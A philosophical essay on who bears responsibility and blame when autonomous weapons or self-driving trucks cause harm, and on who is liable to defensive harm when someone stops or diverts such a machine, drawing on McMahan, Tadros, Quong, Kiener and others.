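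Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but cannot bear full responsibility for them. He thinks it is hard to hold the adults in command responsible because they do not really control what the children do. But the example seems to support the opposite conclusion, since people who send children into battle are among the clearest targets of blame in any war. They cannot excuse themselves by saying that the children made their own choices, because leaving those choices to children was the wrong they committed. Similarly, even if it is unfair to blame an officer for the bombing as if she had ordered it, she may still have been wrong to send out a weapon that might do it.

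### Control over a risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, denies Sparrow's third premise. He accepts for the sake of argument that responsibility requires control, and offers a demanding test that is sufficient for it. A person has control over whether an outcome occurs if there is an order she can give such that:

- if she gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
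- if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

Suppose a commander orders a weapon to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and then has no contact with it. By this test she does not control whether it bombs a particular target, because in a similar situation it might have picked another target or none. But she does control whether the weapon patrols at all, and therefore whether there is a risk that it will bomb someone. Himmelreich calls this risk a probabilistic outcome and thinks controlling it is enough to meet the control condition.

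He supports this with the case of a killer who has two people at his mercy and starts a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer has no control over which one dies, but he is plainly responsible. Since the killer also has bad intentions, Himmelreich adds a case without them. The head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing that the rescue is risky, and both the climber and a ranger die. She must answer for having taken the risk. She is blameworthy only if something more is true, for instance that she decided negligently or recklessly.

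This is a good reply to the claim that commanders have no relevant control, but it shows only that the patrol's commander controls whether to take the risk of sending the weapon out. The outcome she controls is that the weapon goes out and bombs some target or none, which is true of every patrol. Whether she is to blame depends on how large the risk was, what she knew about it, and what she hoped to achieve.

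Some people will still want to say that she is responsible for the deaths of these particular soldiers. Himmelreich points out that they could adopt a weaker idea of control, such as Fischer and Ravizza's, or trace responsibility for the deaths back to her order. They could also accept moral luck, the view that a person can be responsible for outcomes beyond their control.

In the hard version of the truck case, the haulage company controls whether its trucks drive on public roads. If the trucks were safe enough to justify allowing them there, the company's directors would still have to explain that decision to the pedestrian's family. If the directors never asked what the trucks might learn to do, they are to blame for the risk, even though nobody could have predicted this collision.

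### Shared responsibility

Miller also thinks that unpredictability does not remove responsibility. If politicians and commanders deploy a weapon when they know, or should know, that its behaviour is unpredictable, they are morally responsible for the unjust harm it causes. Designers, manufacturers and operators who have the same information share that responsibility. He bases this partly on the precautionary principle, which calls for special caution with a technology whose possible harms people do not understand well. His view conflicts with Matthias's argument that a person must be able to predict what a machine will do to be responsible for it, because Miller thinks that knowing she cannot predict it can be enough.

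On this reply, people can be blameworthy as well as answerable, because deploying a weapon despite a danger they knew of, or should have known of, is often reckless or negligent. But Miller himself thinks that some unpredictability may be acceptable, depending on factors such as the size of the explosive charge, how close civilians are, and what is at stake in the war. When a risk is acceptable and people have taken proper care, an unlucky outcome does not make them blameworthy.

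Sharing responsibility also requires more than sharing information. An engineer who warned that a system was unsafe may have had the same information as the manager who overruled her, but she is much less to blame, if at all. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, answers Sparrow by placing the problem within the military chain of command. A chain of command helps because it records who had the authority to decide. A company that buys its software from one firm and its sensors from another may have no such record.

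### Too many people to answer

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that a great many people are responsible for harm caused by automated systems, and rejects the idea that no one is. He means answerability, which he defines more broadly than the philosophers discussed earlier do. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. She need not be at fault, and the harm need not reflect her judgement.

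Kiener's main example comes from Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who has taken every care runs over a child. If the driver shrugged and said that it was bad luck and nothing to do with him, he would be treating the parents with contempt. He owes it to them to say what happened and that he had been careful, even if they already know. Kiener concludes that the driver is "strictly" answerable, meaning answerable without fault. He presents this as the best explanation of what the driver owes the parents, not as a proof.

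With automated systems, many people are in the driver's position. In one of Kiener's cases, Carol writes software that speeds up a car when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a short gap in fog for clear conditions. Dan, the owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip badly on wet roads. The car speeds up in a gap in the fog, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan must both answer for it because each contributed to it and had a duty to guard against crashes. If testers, regulators and interface designers are added, more people must answer, and none of them can avoid answering because others were involved too.

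Causing the harm still matters. If Dan's settings make a car speed up, and a fault in Carol's backup system would have done the same a moment later, only Dan is answerable for the crash. Kiener's condition also excludes a supervisor whose alert came too late for her to make a difference, though the family might still want to hear from her as a witness.

Kiener's account leaves open whether anyone is to blame, which he acknowledges is a separate question that an investigation may or may not settle by finding fault. But he does meet part of Sparrow's demand, because Sparrow thinks grieving relatives are owed, among other things, an account of why the person died and who was responsible. Kiener also asks why anyone would need blame once there is a fair practice of holding people answerable. One reason is that careful and careless people are treated alike when all they owe is an explanation.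 A developer who hid a known fault could give the family a full and accurate account of what he did, and they would still have good reason to resent him.

Kiener thinks that having so many answerable people creates its own problem, because it is impractical to call all of them to account and unjust to pick out a few arbitrarily. The injustice seems a less serious difficulty than the impracticality. Kiener suggests that people with a larger share of responsibility may have a stronger duty to answer, and that it may be appropriate to go to them first, so starting with the person who approved the release would not be arbitrary.

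### Whether a gap would matter

Lauwaert and Oimann argue in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* that a machine's autonomy does not necessarily create a responsibility gap, in which no one is responsible. They also argue that such a gap would not necessarily be a problem, rejecting the assumption, explicit in Sparrow's first premise, that someone always ought to be responsible.

They also separate a gap, which exists only if a complete investigation would find nobody to blame, from two problems that resemble it. If you step in chewing gum, someone is to blame for dropping it, but you will probably never find out who. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, many people had contributed. One crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, another person had failed to check them, and the designers had left out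 lights that the ship should have had. Several of these people were to blame, but it is hard to say how much each of them was.

In many cases where no one seems to be to blame, someone probably was at fault but the evidence is missing. After a crash, investigators may lack records of who approved an update or what the tests showed, and people can easily mistake this lack of evidence for a lack of fault. Better records would solve that problem, but they would not help in cases where no one was at fault.

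Lauwaert and Oimann describe a gap as a case in which people want to punish someone but no one is a candidate for punishment. Someone may still be to blame in such a case. A manager, for example, might deserve criticism for a careless staffing decision that no court should punish.

Whether a gap in blame is bad depends on why there is no one to blame. If everyone took proper care and the risk was worth taking, the absence of blame is correct, as it is for the lorry driver, though the family may still need an explanation and money. Himmelreich also hesitates to call gaps problematic in themselves. He defines a gap as a case where an agent that can decide but cannot be responsible does something for which a human would have been responsible. He notices that this definition also covers animals, and few people think a dog's behaviour creates a moral problem of this kind. A gap would be bad if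 companies could create one deliberately by building systems so opaque that nobody could foresee their failures, but the companies could then be blamed for deciding to build them that way.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose filling the gap by agreement. A person in high office could accept responsibility beforehand for what autonomous weapons do, even if nothing but the agreement connected her to their actions. In exchange, she would have the prestige of the office. Champagne and Tonkens deny that responsibility must come from control, but they do not dispute Sparrow's account of control itself.

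Kiener also thinks that suitably placed people can make themselves responsible by declaring that they are, but he objects to extending this to blame. If the commander was at fault, she is blameworthy whatever she signed, and if she was not, her signature cannot make blame fitting, just as nobody can become guilty of a theft by agreeing in advance to be guilty of it. The objection seems decisive against accepting blame, but it doesn't rule out accepting a duty to pay, since people regularly take on debts and guarantees by agreement.

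Kiener defends a narrower power. People who took part in developing or using a system can make themselves answerable for its harms, before or after they occur, much as people can bind themselves with a promise. The family then has a claim to an explanation, and perhaps an apology, from a particular person. If many people are already answerable, as Kiener argues in his later work, volunteering also lets the family turn to one person without singling anyone out unjustly. The weakness is that people may not volunteer, though an employer could make accepting this responsibility a condition of certain jobs.

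Such a condition could do some good if it came with authority. A safety director who has agreed to answer for every collision, and who can take the trucks off the road, has a strong reason to learn how they behave. If she then ignores the test reports, she is blameworthy because she neglected her duties, not because she signed an agreement. But a company could give the title to a junior employee who has no power to stop the trucks.

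### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes the opposite error in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame when a complex system fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. On Flight 447, ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, suddenly flying by hand, stalled the aircraft. They made serious errors, but automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand.

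A responsibility gap and a moral crumple zone can arise from the same facts. If an operator has little control and investigators look no further back than the crash, they can conclude that no one is to blame, or they can blame the operator. Both conclusions overlook earlier decisions about staffing, training and alerts.

Experiments suggest that the public readily blames operators. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Two drivers shared control of the car, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one of them made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both a human and a machine made errors, participants blamed the machine less.

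In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, Niek Beckers and colleagues (2022) studied how people assign responsibility to the driver, the vehicle and the manufacturer when automation fails and the driver has to take over at once. Participants recognised that the automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but still put most of the blame on the driver.

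Participants seem to accept that the driver lacked control and then blame the driver anyway. This may be a mistake, or they may be blaming the driver for something earlier, such as trusting the automation or letting their attention drift. The second explanation would be a case of tracing, and the blame could be reasonable. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to ask participants what they thought the driver had done wrong, and then vary whether the driver had a fair chance to do better.

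Studies like these measure how people assign blame, which helps predict how jurors, journalists and employers might react to a crash. They cannot establish who is blameworthy, because a majority can blame someone unfairly. They also give us reason to be cautious about our intuitions. If most people would blame the truck's supervisor even when her alert came too late, the feeling that she must have done something wrong is weak evidence that she did.

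## What makes a person liable to defensive harm

McMahan sets four conditions for liability to a lethal attack: a wrongful threat, responsibility for that threat, necessity and proportionality. Philosophers disagree most about responsibility, both how much of it a person must have and whether it is the right test at all. In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, McMahan (2005) uses the case of a careful driver to argue that a person can be responsible enough to be liable without being to blame.

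### The conscientious driver

McMahan imagines a driver who keeps her car in good order and always drives carefully. One day a freak event sends her car out of control towards a pedestrian, who will die unless he blows up the car with an explosive device he happens to have. The driver has been unlucky, not malicious, reckless or negligent.

McMahan thinks the pedestrian may kill the driver without wronging her. She chose to drive for her own purposes, knowing there was a tiny risk that she would lose control of the car and endanger innocent people. The pedestrian could also have avoided the accident, by staying at home, so having a choice isn't enough to make the driver liable. McMahan thinks she is liable because she chose an activity that imposes risks on others. He admits that this moral difference between them is slight, but since the harm cannot be divided, he thinks it is fairer for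 the driver to suffer all of it than for the pedestrian to.

Legally, she would not have to compensate the pedestrian if she had only injured him, because she took proper care. McMahan thinks making her pay would be closer to justice, though he accepts that such a rule might have bad effects.

Many people hesitate to call the driver liable if she is taking an ambulance to an accident. McMahan doubts that her good purpose removes her liability, since reaching the accident would not justify knowingly killing a pedestrian. He also sees no clear line between her and someone driving a child to the doctor, or a sick dog to the vet. But the lack of a clear line doesn't show that the ambulance driver is as liable as the person driving the dog. The ambulance driver takes her risk for the public, which includes the pedestrian, and that seems a good reason to think she is less liable.

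### Wrongful threats and responsibility for them

A harm is wrongful here if the person harmed is not liable to it and has not consented to it. An attacker therefore cannot claim self-defence against a victim who fights back with proportionate force, because the attacker is liable to that force.

A person can wrong others while acting with justification. McMahan describes a pilot in a just war who bombs a military site on a border, knowing that the blast will kill civilians in a neutral country. If the attack is important enough to be justified, the pilot is not liable, because people do not lose their rights by acting justifiably. McMahan still thinks that the civilians may shoot the pilot down, since they need not submit to being wronged, that the pilot may defend himself against them, and that outsiders must stay neutral.

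On McMahan's account, a person is responsible for a threat only if they can act for reasons and voluntarily did something that led to it. The act must also have carried a foreseeable risk and lacked objective justification, which depends on the facts and not on what the person could have known. Some people who are about to kill someone do not meet these conditions. If a villain pushes a man off a cliff towards you, the man is no more responsible for the threat than a boulder would be. Judith Jarvis Thomson thinks you may kill him anyway, because he will otherwise violate your right not to be killed. McMahan denies that a falling body can violate a right, and he still holds that such a person has no more forfeited his right to life than a bystander has (McMahan 2018).

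Foreseeability also explains why a stranger isn't liable if a villain has secretly wired his phone so that pressing "send" will set off a bomb next to you. The stranger is about to press the button freely, but making a call is not the kind of act that endangers anyone. Burri doubts that foreseeability can distinguish the driver from other blameless agents in a principled way. The worry is fair, because almost any act could harm someone in strange enough circumstances.

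The causal link must also be of the right kind. A murderer's mother could have foreseen a tiny chance that her child would kill someone, but having a child does not make her responsible for what he later does. But an official whose dishonest legal arguments allow interrogators to torture suspects may be liable to defensive harm, even though the interrogators carry out the torture.

### Rival accounts and the driver

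Ferzan's *Culpable Aggression* (2012) bases liability on fault. She argues that a defender does not wrong an aggressor by using force against him if he intends to kill her purposely, knowingly or recklessly, has no justification or excuse, and will succeed unless she kills him. The defender also does not wrong someone by using force against him if he knows that his conduct may make her believe all this and has no justification or excuse for it. That would cover a person who pretends to attack a stranger as a joke. The conscientious driver fits neither description, so she is not liable. According to McMahan, Ferzan holds that violence against an innocent person is unjustified even if that person poses a real threat, although the defender may have an excuse.

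This view is attractive because it seems harsh for anyone to lose their right to life through bad luck. But the pedestrian is unlucky too, and it was the driver who introduced the risk by driving. If the two have equal rights, the pedestrian's self-defence is at best excusable, which seems a strange judgement of someone trying not to be run over.

Jonathan Quong also denies that the driver is liable, but he does not rely on her lack of fault. On his account, as Christie (2022) explains, people become liable by treating others as if they lacked rights that people normally have. Careful driving does not treat pedestrians this way, since it is a permissible practice even assuming they have all their usual rights, partly because its risks do not fall disproportionately on some groups.

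In a case that McMahan uses, a man whose car has broken down knocks at a house to ask for a phone. He is the identical twin of an escaped murderer, and the frightened resident, taking him for the murderer, lunges at him with a knife. On Quong's account the resident is liable, unlike the driver, even if her mistake is reasonable. Stabbing the man would be acceptable only if he had lost his right not to be stabbed, and he hasn't. The difference between the two women is real, but it is less clear that it should decide who dies, since neither is at fault and the twin's claim to live is no better than the pedestrian's.

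Even if the driver is not liable, the pedestrian might be allowed to kill her. Some philosophers, including Quong, think that people may give their own lives some priority over others' lives. A stranger who could stop the car has no such reason to prefer the pedestrian, so the driver's liability matters much more in the stranger's case.

In *Duty and Liability*, Victor Tadros instead argues that a person is liable to a harm if she has an enforceable duty to bear it for the purpose in question. Suppose that you must save a drowning child even if you will lose a finger, though you would not have to give up a foot. If you refuse, Tadros thinks that someone may push you into the pond so that the child can climb out over you, even though you will lose the finger. He thinks the same if you are unconscious beside the pond, because although you have refused nothing and forfeited nothing, you never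 had a right to keep your finger if the child would die as a result.

To apply this to the driver, suppose she can still steer into a wall. If she would have a duty to do so even though it would break her leg, the pedestrian may break her leg to save himself. If she would have a duty to do so even though it would kill her, he may kill her. Tadros discusses a somewhat similar case, in which an engineer has worked profitably for years on a remote-controlled plane. Because of a chemical fact that nobody could have known, the plane's material blocks the radio signal, and the plane heads for you. Tadros thinks you may deflect it with a shield even though it will then kill the engineer, because he contributed to the threat and benefited from doing so. But the engineer would not have a duty to throw himself in front of the plane, so you may not drag him there, and he is not liable to be killed.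 The driver knew that driving is risky, so her duty should be stronger than his. But deciding whether she would have a duty to give up her life is about as hard as answering the original question.

McMahan (2012), in *Individual Liability in War*, accepts that enforceable duties can justify harm, but keeps the word "liability" for cases in which someone has forfeited a right. He considers the disagreement over the word comparatively unimportant. One of his examples, however, shows that a duty to bear a harm differs from having no right against it. If Martians will blow up the Earth unless one man lets them kill him, he may have a duty to stay and die, but the Martians still violate his rights by killing him. Oliver (2018), in *Liability and Culpability*, suggests that duties and liabilities often match because the same considerations support both, and that neither produces the other.

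### Is responsibility for the threat necessary or sufficient?

Tadros uses a case with two hired killers to argue that people can be liable to be killed to avert a threat they did not create. Evelyn and Fred, acting separately, have each hired someone to murder Wayne. Both killers arrive at once, and because of where everyone is standing, Wayne can survive only by using Fred as a shield against Evelyn's killer and Evelyn as a shield against Fred's. It seems permissible for him to do this. Tadros explains this by saying that Evelyn and Fred each have a duty to stop the killer they hired. Since neither can, they ought to agree to stop each other's killer, and Wayne may force them to make this exchange.

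McMahan shares the intuition but doubts the explanation. If the gun of Fred's killer jams, Fred no longer threatens Wayne and has no duty to exchange, yet it still seems that Wayne may use him as a shield. Perhaps the attempted murder is itself enough to make Fred liable. McMahan hesitates to accept this because he can't see what would limit it. An attempt Fred made last year, or one on somebody else, might then be enough too. Oliver replies that culpability can set the limit, partly because a person's culpability changes over time, and concludes that a person can be liable to harm that averts a threat without having caused the threat. The cases make this conclusion persuasive for people like Fred, whose fault is closely connected with the danger, but they don't support extending it to blameless people who had nothing to do with a threat. Extending it to them would require something like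 the duty to rescue.

Responsibility does not seem sufficient either. Suppose a climber finds a stranger unconscious under an unstable slope. She risks her life to drag him clear, knowing that her steps might loosen a rock. One comes loose and rolls towards him, and a third person can deflect it only onto the climber, breaking her leg. She chose to take a risk that led to a threat, just as the driver did. But she took it for the stranger's sake, while endangering herself, and he would surely have agreed to it, so it is hard to see why she should be the one harmed. On a plausible account, liability depends on whom the risk was meant to benefit as well as who took it.

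### Necessity and proportionality

Defensive harm is necessary only if no less harmful means would avert the threat equally well. If the pedestrian can jump aside, killing the driver is unnecessary, and on McMahan's view the driver is not liable to be killed. Steinhoff (2015) argues in *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition* that this is true only of innocent aggressors, and that culpable aggressors also lose certain rights against unnecessary force.

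Less harmful means are often less reliable, so a defender needs to know how much harm she may do to be more certain of success. *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War* (Lazar 2010) explains McMahan's answer with the example of someone trying to steal a vase. Breaking a bottle over the thief's head is certain to stop him, while a kick in the shins may not. On this view, the owner may use the bottle if the thief is culpable, but should settle for the kick if he is responsible without being culpable. This limit is narrow proportionality, which restricts the harm a defender may do to people who are liable and becomes stricter as their responsibility decreases.

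In an invented example, a person who is slightly responsible for a threat will kill a victim unless the victim stops her. A death counts as 100 units of harm and a broken leg as 5. Breaking her leg would stop her 95% of the time, and killing her would always stop her. Killing her instead of breaking her leg therefore spares the victim a 5% chance of death, or 5 units of expected harm, but does her 95 more units of harm. Harm to a liable person might count for less than harm to the victim, with a discount that grows with her responsibility. Oliver thinks of liability in roughly this way, as a reason to give less weight to a person's interests.

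| Person posing the threat | Weight of harm to them | Extra harm from killing, after weighting | Expected harm spared to the victim | May the victim kill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly responsible | 0.9 | 95 × 0.9 = 85.5 | 5 | No, only break the leg |
| Fully culpable | 0.02 | 95 × 0.02 = 1.9 | 5 | Yes |

If breaking the leg always worked, killing would protect the victim no better, so the necessity condition would rule it out in both rows. If killing were the only defence, the slightly responsible person's death would count as 90 against the victim's 100, so the victim would be permitted to kill her. McMahan says the same of the driver.

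With the same weights, though, the victim would have to settle for breaking the leg even if it failed half the time. That is a lot to ask of someone who did nothing to create the danger. Ford does think that a defender must share burdens or risks equally with a non-culpable threat if both can then survive, and that this obligation weakens as the threat's culpability grows. McMahan more cautiously suggests that the pedestrian might have to accept an injury, particularly a non-severe one, if that would let him stop the driver without killing her. McMahan's view seems more reasonable, because the driver, not the pedestrian, created the risk.

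Wide proportionality limits harm to people who are not liable. If blowing up the car would also kill two people at a bus stop, the pedestrian may not do it, however culpable the driver is. Their deaths count in full, and saving one life does not justify them. Harm to such people can be proportionate when enough is at stake, as when the pilot bombs the military site.

### How liability varies

A person's liability can change even when what they did stays the same. Lazar describes a gunsmith who legally sells a gun to a man who then attacks his former boss. The gunsmith is blameless, but on McMahan's account she bears some responsibility because selling weapons is risky. As long as the boss can save himself by stopping the attacker, she is not liable to be harmed, because the attacker is much more responsible than she is. If the boss could survive only by using her as a shield, Lazar thinks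 McMahan would have to allow it, and he finds this hard to believe.

McMahan has a possible answer, since he thinks that using a person to avert a threat is harder to justify than stopping a person who poses one. If someone tampers with your brakes to kill you, and you can avoid going over a cliff only by steering into him, you may do so, because he is culpable. McMahan suggests that responsibility without culpability may be enough to make a person liable to defensive killing but not to being used in this way. If so, the gunsmith would not be liable to being used, because he is responsible but not culpable.

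A person's liability also depends on the defender's alternatives. In an example from McMahan (2011), *Who is Morally Liable to be Killed in War*, a minimally responsible person will paralyse you completely unless you do the same to him. If those are the only options, he is liable to total paralysis. If you could instead defend yourself by losing a finger and leaving him the use of his arms, he would be liable only to the partial paralysis, and you would have to accept losing the finger. A culpable attacker would be liable to total paralysis in either case. McMahan adds that when you cannot share the harm with a minimally responsible person, you may owe him some compensation afterwards, even though he was liable to the harm you inflicted.

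The number of people killed matters for similar reasons. McMahan thinks that you may kill a thousand culpable attackers, one after another, if each would otherwise kill you, but not a thousand people who are each only slightly responsible. The weights in the example above cannot explain this contrast, because at 2 units each, the deaths of 51 culpable attackers would already outweigh yours. McMahan suggests that killing a slightly responsible person leaves some unfairness, because sharing the harm would have been fairer, and that this unfairness adds up with each killing. Killing a culpable attacker leaves none, because the attacker should have borne all the harm.

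The size of a person's causal contribution also affects liability. If a thousand people each contribute a little to one threat, harming any one of them usually does little to reduce it, so the case for that person's liability is weak.

### Lazar's dilemma

War combines all of these factors, and Lazar argues that McMahan's account cannot give acceptable answers about it. McMahan holds that most soldiers who fight for an unjust cause are liable to attack and that most civilians on their side are not. Lazar thinks the two groups are too alike for the account to separate them in this way.

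Many soldiers contribute very little to the killing. A large American aircraft carrier has a crew of more than 5,500 but only sixty to eighty aircraft. A study of the Second World War claimed that only 15 to 25 percent of Allied soldiers who could have fired their weapons did so, though critics have attacked its methods. Many soldiers also have excuses, because governments mislead them about the reasons for a war or force them to fight. Iraqi conscripts in both Gulf Wars faced the death penalty for desertion. Civilians contribute too, since they vote, pay taxes and make military supplies, and a maths teacher may teach a future gunner the skills he needs.

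If slight responsibility is enough for liability, a great many civilians become legitimate targets, which Lazar calls the "total war" objection. If liability requires much more responsibility, many soldiers are not liable, and an army can seldom tell which ones. The army could then hardly fight a just war without wrongfully killing people, so anyone who accepted the account would have to be a pacifist in practice.

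McMahan replies that soldiers and civilians impose different risks. A soldier who goes armed into a war zone is ready to kill, and he puts innocent people in serious danger even if he never fires. Since he knows this, he has a strong duty to find out whether the war is just. The planes on a carrier could not fly without its support crew, whereas one citizen's vote or taxes make almost no difference, and people are justified in paying taxes, which mostly serve other purposes. McMahan compares the soldier to a driver who means to run you over if he finds you, and civilians to ordinary motorists.

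He also argues that killing civilians almost never works as a defence. It does not disarm anyone, so it can help only by terrorising the survivors, which uses the victims as a means. He suggests that if about 95% of soldiers are liable and the other side cannot tell which, killing the rest is comparable to unintended harm to bystanders, and wide proportionality governs it. Others have added that harmless soldiers are still dangerous because they draw fire away from their comrades. Lazar objects that this is circular, since they draw fire only because the other side has decided to shoot at them.

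McMahan's reply is convincing for most soldiers and most civilians in most wars. But much of it depends on killing civilians being ineffective, so their safety depends on military circumstances as well as on their own behavior. McMahan accepts that a barely responsible civilian could be liable to be killed if killing her would prevent a small contribution that, together with many others, was just enough to cause an innocent person's death. He doesn't find this counterintuitive. Lazar would reject it, along with McMahan's verdict on the conscientious driver, because he thinks slight responsibility is never an adequate ground for killing anyone. The dilemma makes it harder to defend the claim that the pedestrian may kill the driver, though it doesn't show that McMahan's position is inconsistent.

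## Who may be harmed to stop or divert a machine

A pedestrian who blows up the runaway truck does not wrong it, because a truck has no rights. It also cannot be liable, since liability is the loss of a right. Someone who wrecked it for fun would wrong the haulage company that owns it, but the company's claim to an undamaged truck is weak compared with a person's life. The decision is equally easy for a soldier who can shoot down a drone over an empty field, and the soldier need not know who built it.

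The decision is harder when stopping or diverting the machine would injure someone, such as the courier in the truck. It then matters who is responsible for the threat and whether harming the responsible person would avert it.

### If the machine had moral standing

Destroying a machine would also be harder to justify if it had moral standing, meaning that how it was treated mattered for the machine's own sake. Sparrow thinks a machine that could be punished would be a moral person. But a machine might be able to suffer, as many animals can, without understanding why killing people is wrong.

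On McMahan's account, a truck with a mind of this kind would not be liable because, like the man whom a villain pushes off a cliff, it would not be responsible for the threat. Thomson's account seems to permit the pedestrian to destroy it anyway, but on McMahan's the pedestrian would need another justification, such as that destroying the truck is the lesser evil. The pedestrian's life would clearly outweigh the truck's interests if they counted for about as much as a dog's, but if they counted for as much as a person's, a bystander would have no obvious reason to save the pedestrian instead of the truck.

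A machine that could recognise moral reasons and act on them might be liable itself, as a human attacker is. Its developer could still share the responsibility, particularly if he knew it was dangerous.

The necessity condition would also require a defender to avoid harming the machine more than needed. People can often pause a program and start it again later, or restore it from a copy. If pausing the truck's computer would stop the truck as reliably as destroying it, destroying it would do unnecessary harm. None of this applies to today's systems if they lack consciousness or understanding, as most of the writers in Porter and colleagues' survey think.

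### Responsible people and whether harming them would help

Suppose the developer is at home, two hundred miles from the pedestrian. He is responsible for the threat and probably culpable, but nothing anyone does to him will turn the truck. Since necessity is one of McMahan's conditions for liability, the developer is not liable to defensive harm. The same is true of most programmers, because they finish their work long before anyone is in danger, and by then the threat no longer depends on them.

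The developer loses the protection if he can still stop the truck. If he alone has the code that would stop it and he refuses to enter it, a bystander may painfully twist his arm until he does. He also loses the protection if the bystander can shift the harm to him, for example because he is standing on the pavement. Tadros thinks you may deflect the remote-controlled plane even if this kills the engineer, who could not have known about the flaw. The developer did know, so the case for deflecting the truck towards him is stronger. Deflecting it does not use him as a shield either, because the pedestrian would be just as safe if the developer were not there. It seems permissible, provided there is no empty stretch of road to steer into.

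However, the bystander would have to know which person is the developer. Someone with two seconds to act sees two strangers and has no reason to prefer either, so the developer's liability will seldom guide a bystander's choice.

The manager contributed less directly. Overloading the supervisor did not cause the fault, but it foreseeably made her less likely to stop the truck in time, so the manager is responsible to some extent on McMahan's account. If the truck could go towards either the manager or the developer, it should probably go towards the developer, just as the attacker in Lazar's example should bear harm before the gunsmith. But a company that deploys trucks usually keeps some control over them. If someone could stop the fleet from the depot and the manager were blocking the door, pushing the manager aside would save the pedestrian.

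Taking a job in which a missed alert can kill does not by itself make the supervisor liable. McMahan's conscientious driver becomes liable just by choosing to drive, but driving adds danger to the road, while watching trucks removes some of it. If she had turned the job down, the company might have had nobody watching those eight screens.

It would be different if she had fallen asleep beside the stop button. A colleague would then be permitted to shove her aside to reach it, even if she fell and broke her wrist. Tadros's account explains this well. She has a duty to stop the truck even if doing so would break her wrist, so when she doesn't act, someone else may inflict that injury on her to stop it.

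Attacking a military commander who is responsible for a threat can sometimes stop it. Suppose a commander in an unjust war has sent an autonomous weapon to attack a village. If she guides it from a control station, destroying the station would end the attack, and the defenders may kill her if nothing less harmful would work. If the weapon needs no contact after launch, killing her will not save the village, but it might prevent the next launch, which could be enough to make her liable. Wide proportionality also limits how much harm bombing the station may do to cleaners and other people inside who are not liable.

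A machine's independence therefore affects defence differently from blame. Matthias and Sparrow think it can excuse the people who made or used the machine from blame. But those people may be fully responsible for a threat and still not be liable to defensive harm, because harming them would not stop the machine.

### The courier and the pedestrian

The courier is different because anyone who crashes the truck harms whoever is inside. Suppose a bystander can send it into a wall. The courier has a 20% chance of dying if the truck swerves, and the pedestrian has a 60% chance of dying if it goes straight. Nobody else is in danger.

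Simple harm reduction favours swerving, because swerving lowers the expected number of deaths from 0.6 to 0.2. This approach ignores what the courier and the pedestrian did to get into this situation.

On McMahan's account, the courier's responsibility depends on whether the truck would have made the trip without him. If it would have, he did not contribute to the threat and is a bystander who happens to be inside the truck. If the company sends the truck out only when someone can carry the parcels to the door, he is more like the conscientious driver, though he has less control. Either way, his responsibility is slight at most. If harm to him counts at 0.9 of its full weight, as in the earlier example of a slightly responsible person, his 20% risk counts as 18%.

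That discount would rarely change the decision. The bystander should swerve as long as 0.9 times the courier's risk is less than 60%, or his risk is below about 67%. Under harm reduction, the limit is 60%, so the two views differ only when the courier's risk is between 60% and about 67%.

On Ferzan's account, the courier is not liable because he is not culpable. He is not liable on Quong's account either, because he does not treat pedestrians as if they lacked rights by riding in a delivery truck. The bystander might still be permitted to swerve as the lesser evil, but this would endanger someone who still has a right not to be harmed, so the benefit would have to be much greater than the harm. Many philosophers accept turning a runaway trolley away from five people towards one, but few accept killing one stranger to save another. A risk three times as great falls somewhere between these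 two cases.

On Tadros's account, the answer depends on whether the courier would have a duty to accept a 20% chance of death to spare the pedestrian a 60% chance. If he were only a passer-by, he probably would not, since Tadros does not think you must sacrifice even a foot to save a drowning child. The courier's duty could be stronger because he contributes to the threat and earns a wage from the trip, but it is hard to say how much stronger.

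These philosophers developed their accounts mainly for human attackers and drivers, so the verdicts in the table are inferred from their views rather than stated by them. In the last column, the bystander can send the truck towards the developer, who would then have a 90% chance of dying.

| Account | Courier 20%, pedestrian 60% | Courier 60%, pedestrian 60% | Developer 90%, pedestrian 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
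| Simple harm reduction | Swerve | Either | Go straight |
| McMahan | Swerve | Swerve only if the courier is partly responsible | Divert |
| Ferzan | Swerve only as the lesser evil | Go straight | Divert, if past recklessness is enough |
| Quong | Swerve only as the lesser evil | Go straight | Divert |
| Tadros | Depends on the courier's duty | Probably go straight | Divert |

The case in the last column is the best reason to reject simple harm reduction, which protects the developer at the pedestrian's expense even though the developer knowingly left the fault in the truck. The case in the first column is less troubling for simple harm reduction, because the difference in risk is large and every account can permit swerving.

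### Dividing the risk in advance

Unlike a bystander with only seconds to act, a programmer can decide how a truck should distribute risk before it leaves the factory. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen argues that self-driving vehicles should by default put more of the risk on their users than on innocent people outside.

Kauppinen describes three students who race home from a party and jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver cannot brake in time, so she can either hit them or steer onto the footpath, where a man called Sven is walking back to work. Steering towards Sven would probably save more lives, but Kauppinen thinks it would be wrong, because the students recklessly created the danger and Sven did not. In a second version, three marathon runners take a wrong turn because of misleading signs. They reasonably believe the road is closed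 to traffic, so they have as strong a claim to protection as the man on the footpath, and the driver should save the greater number.

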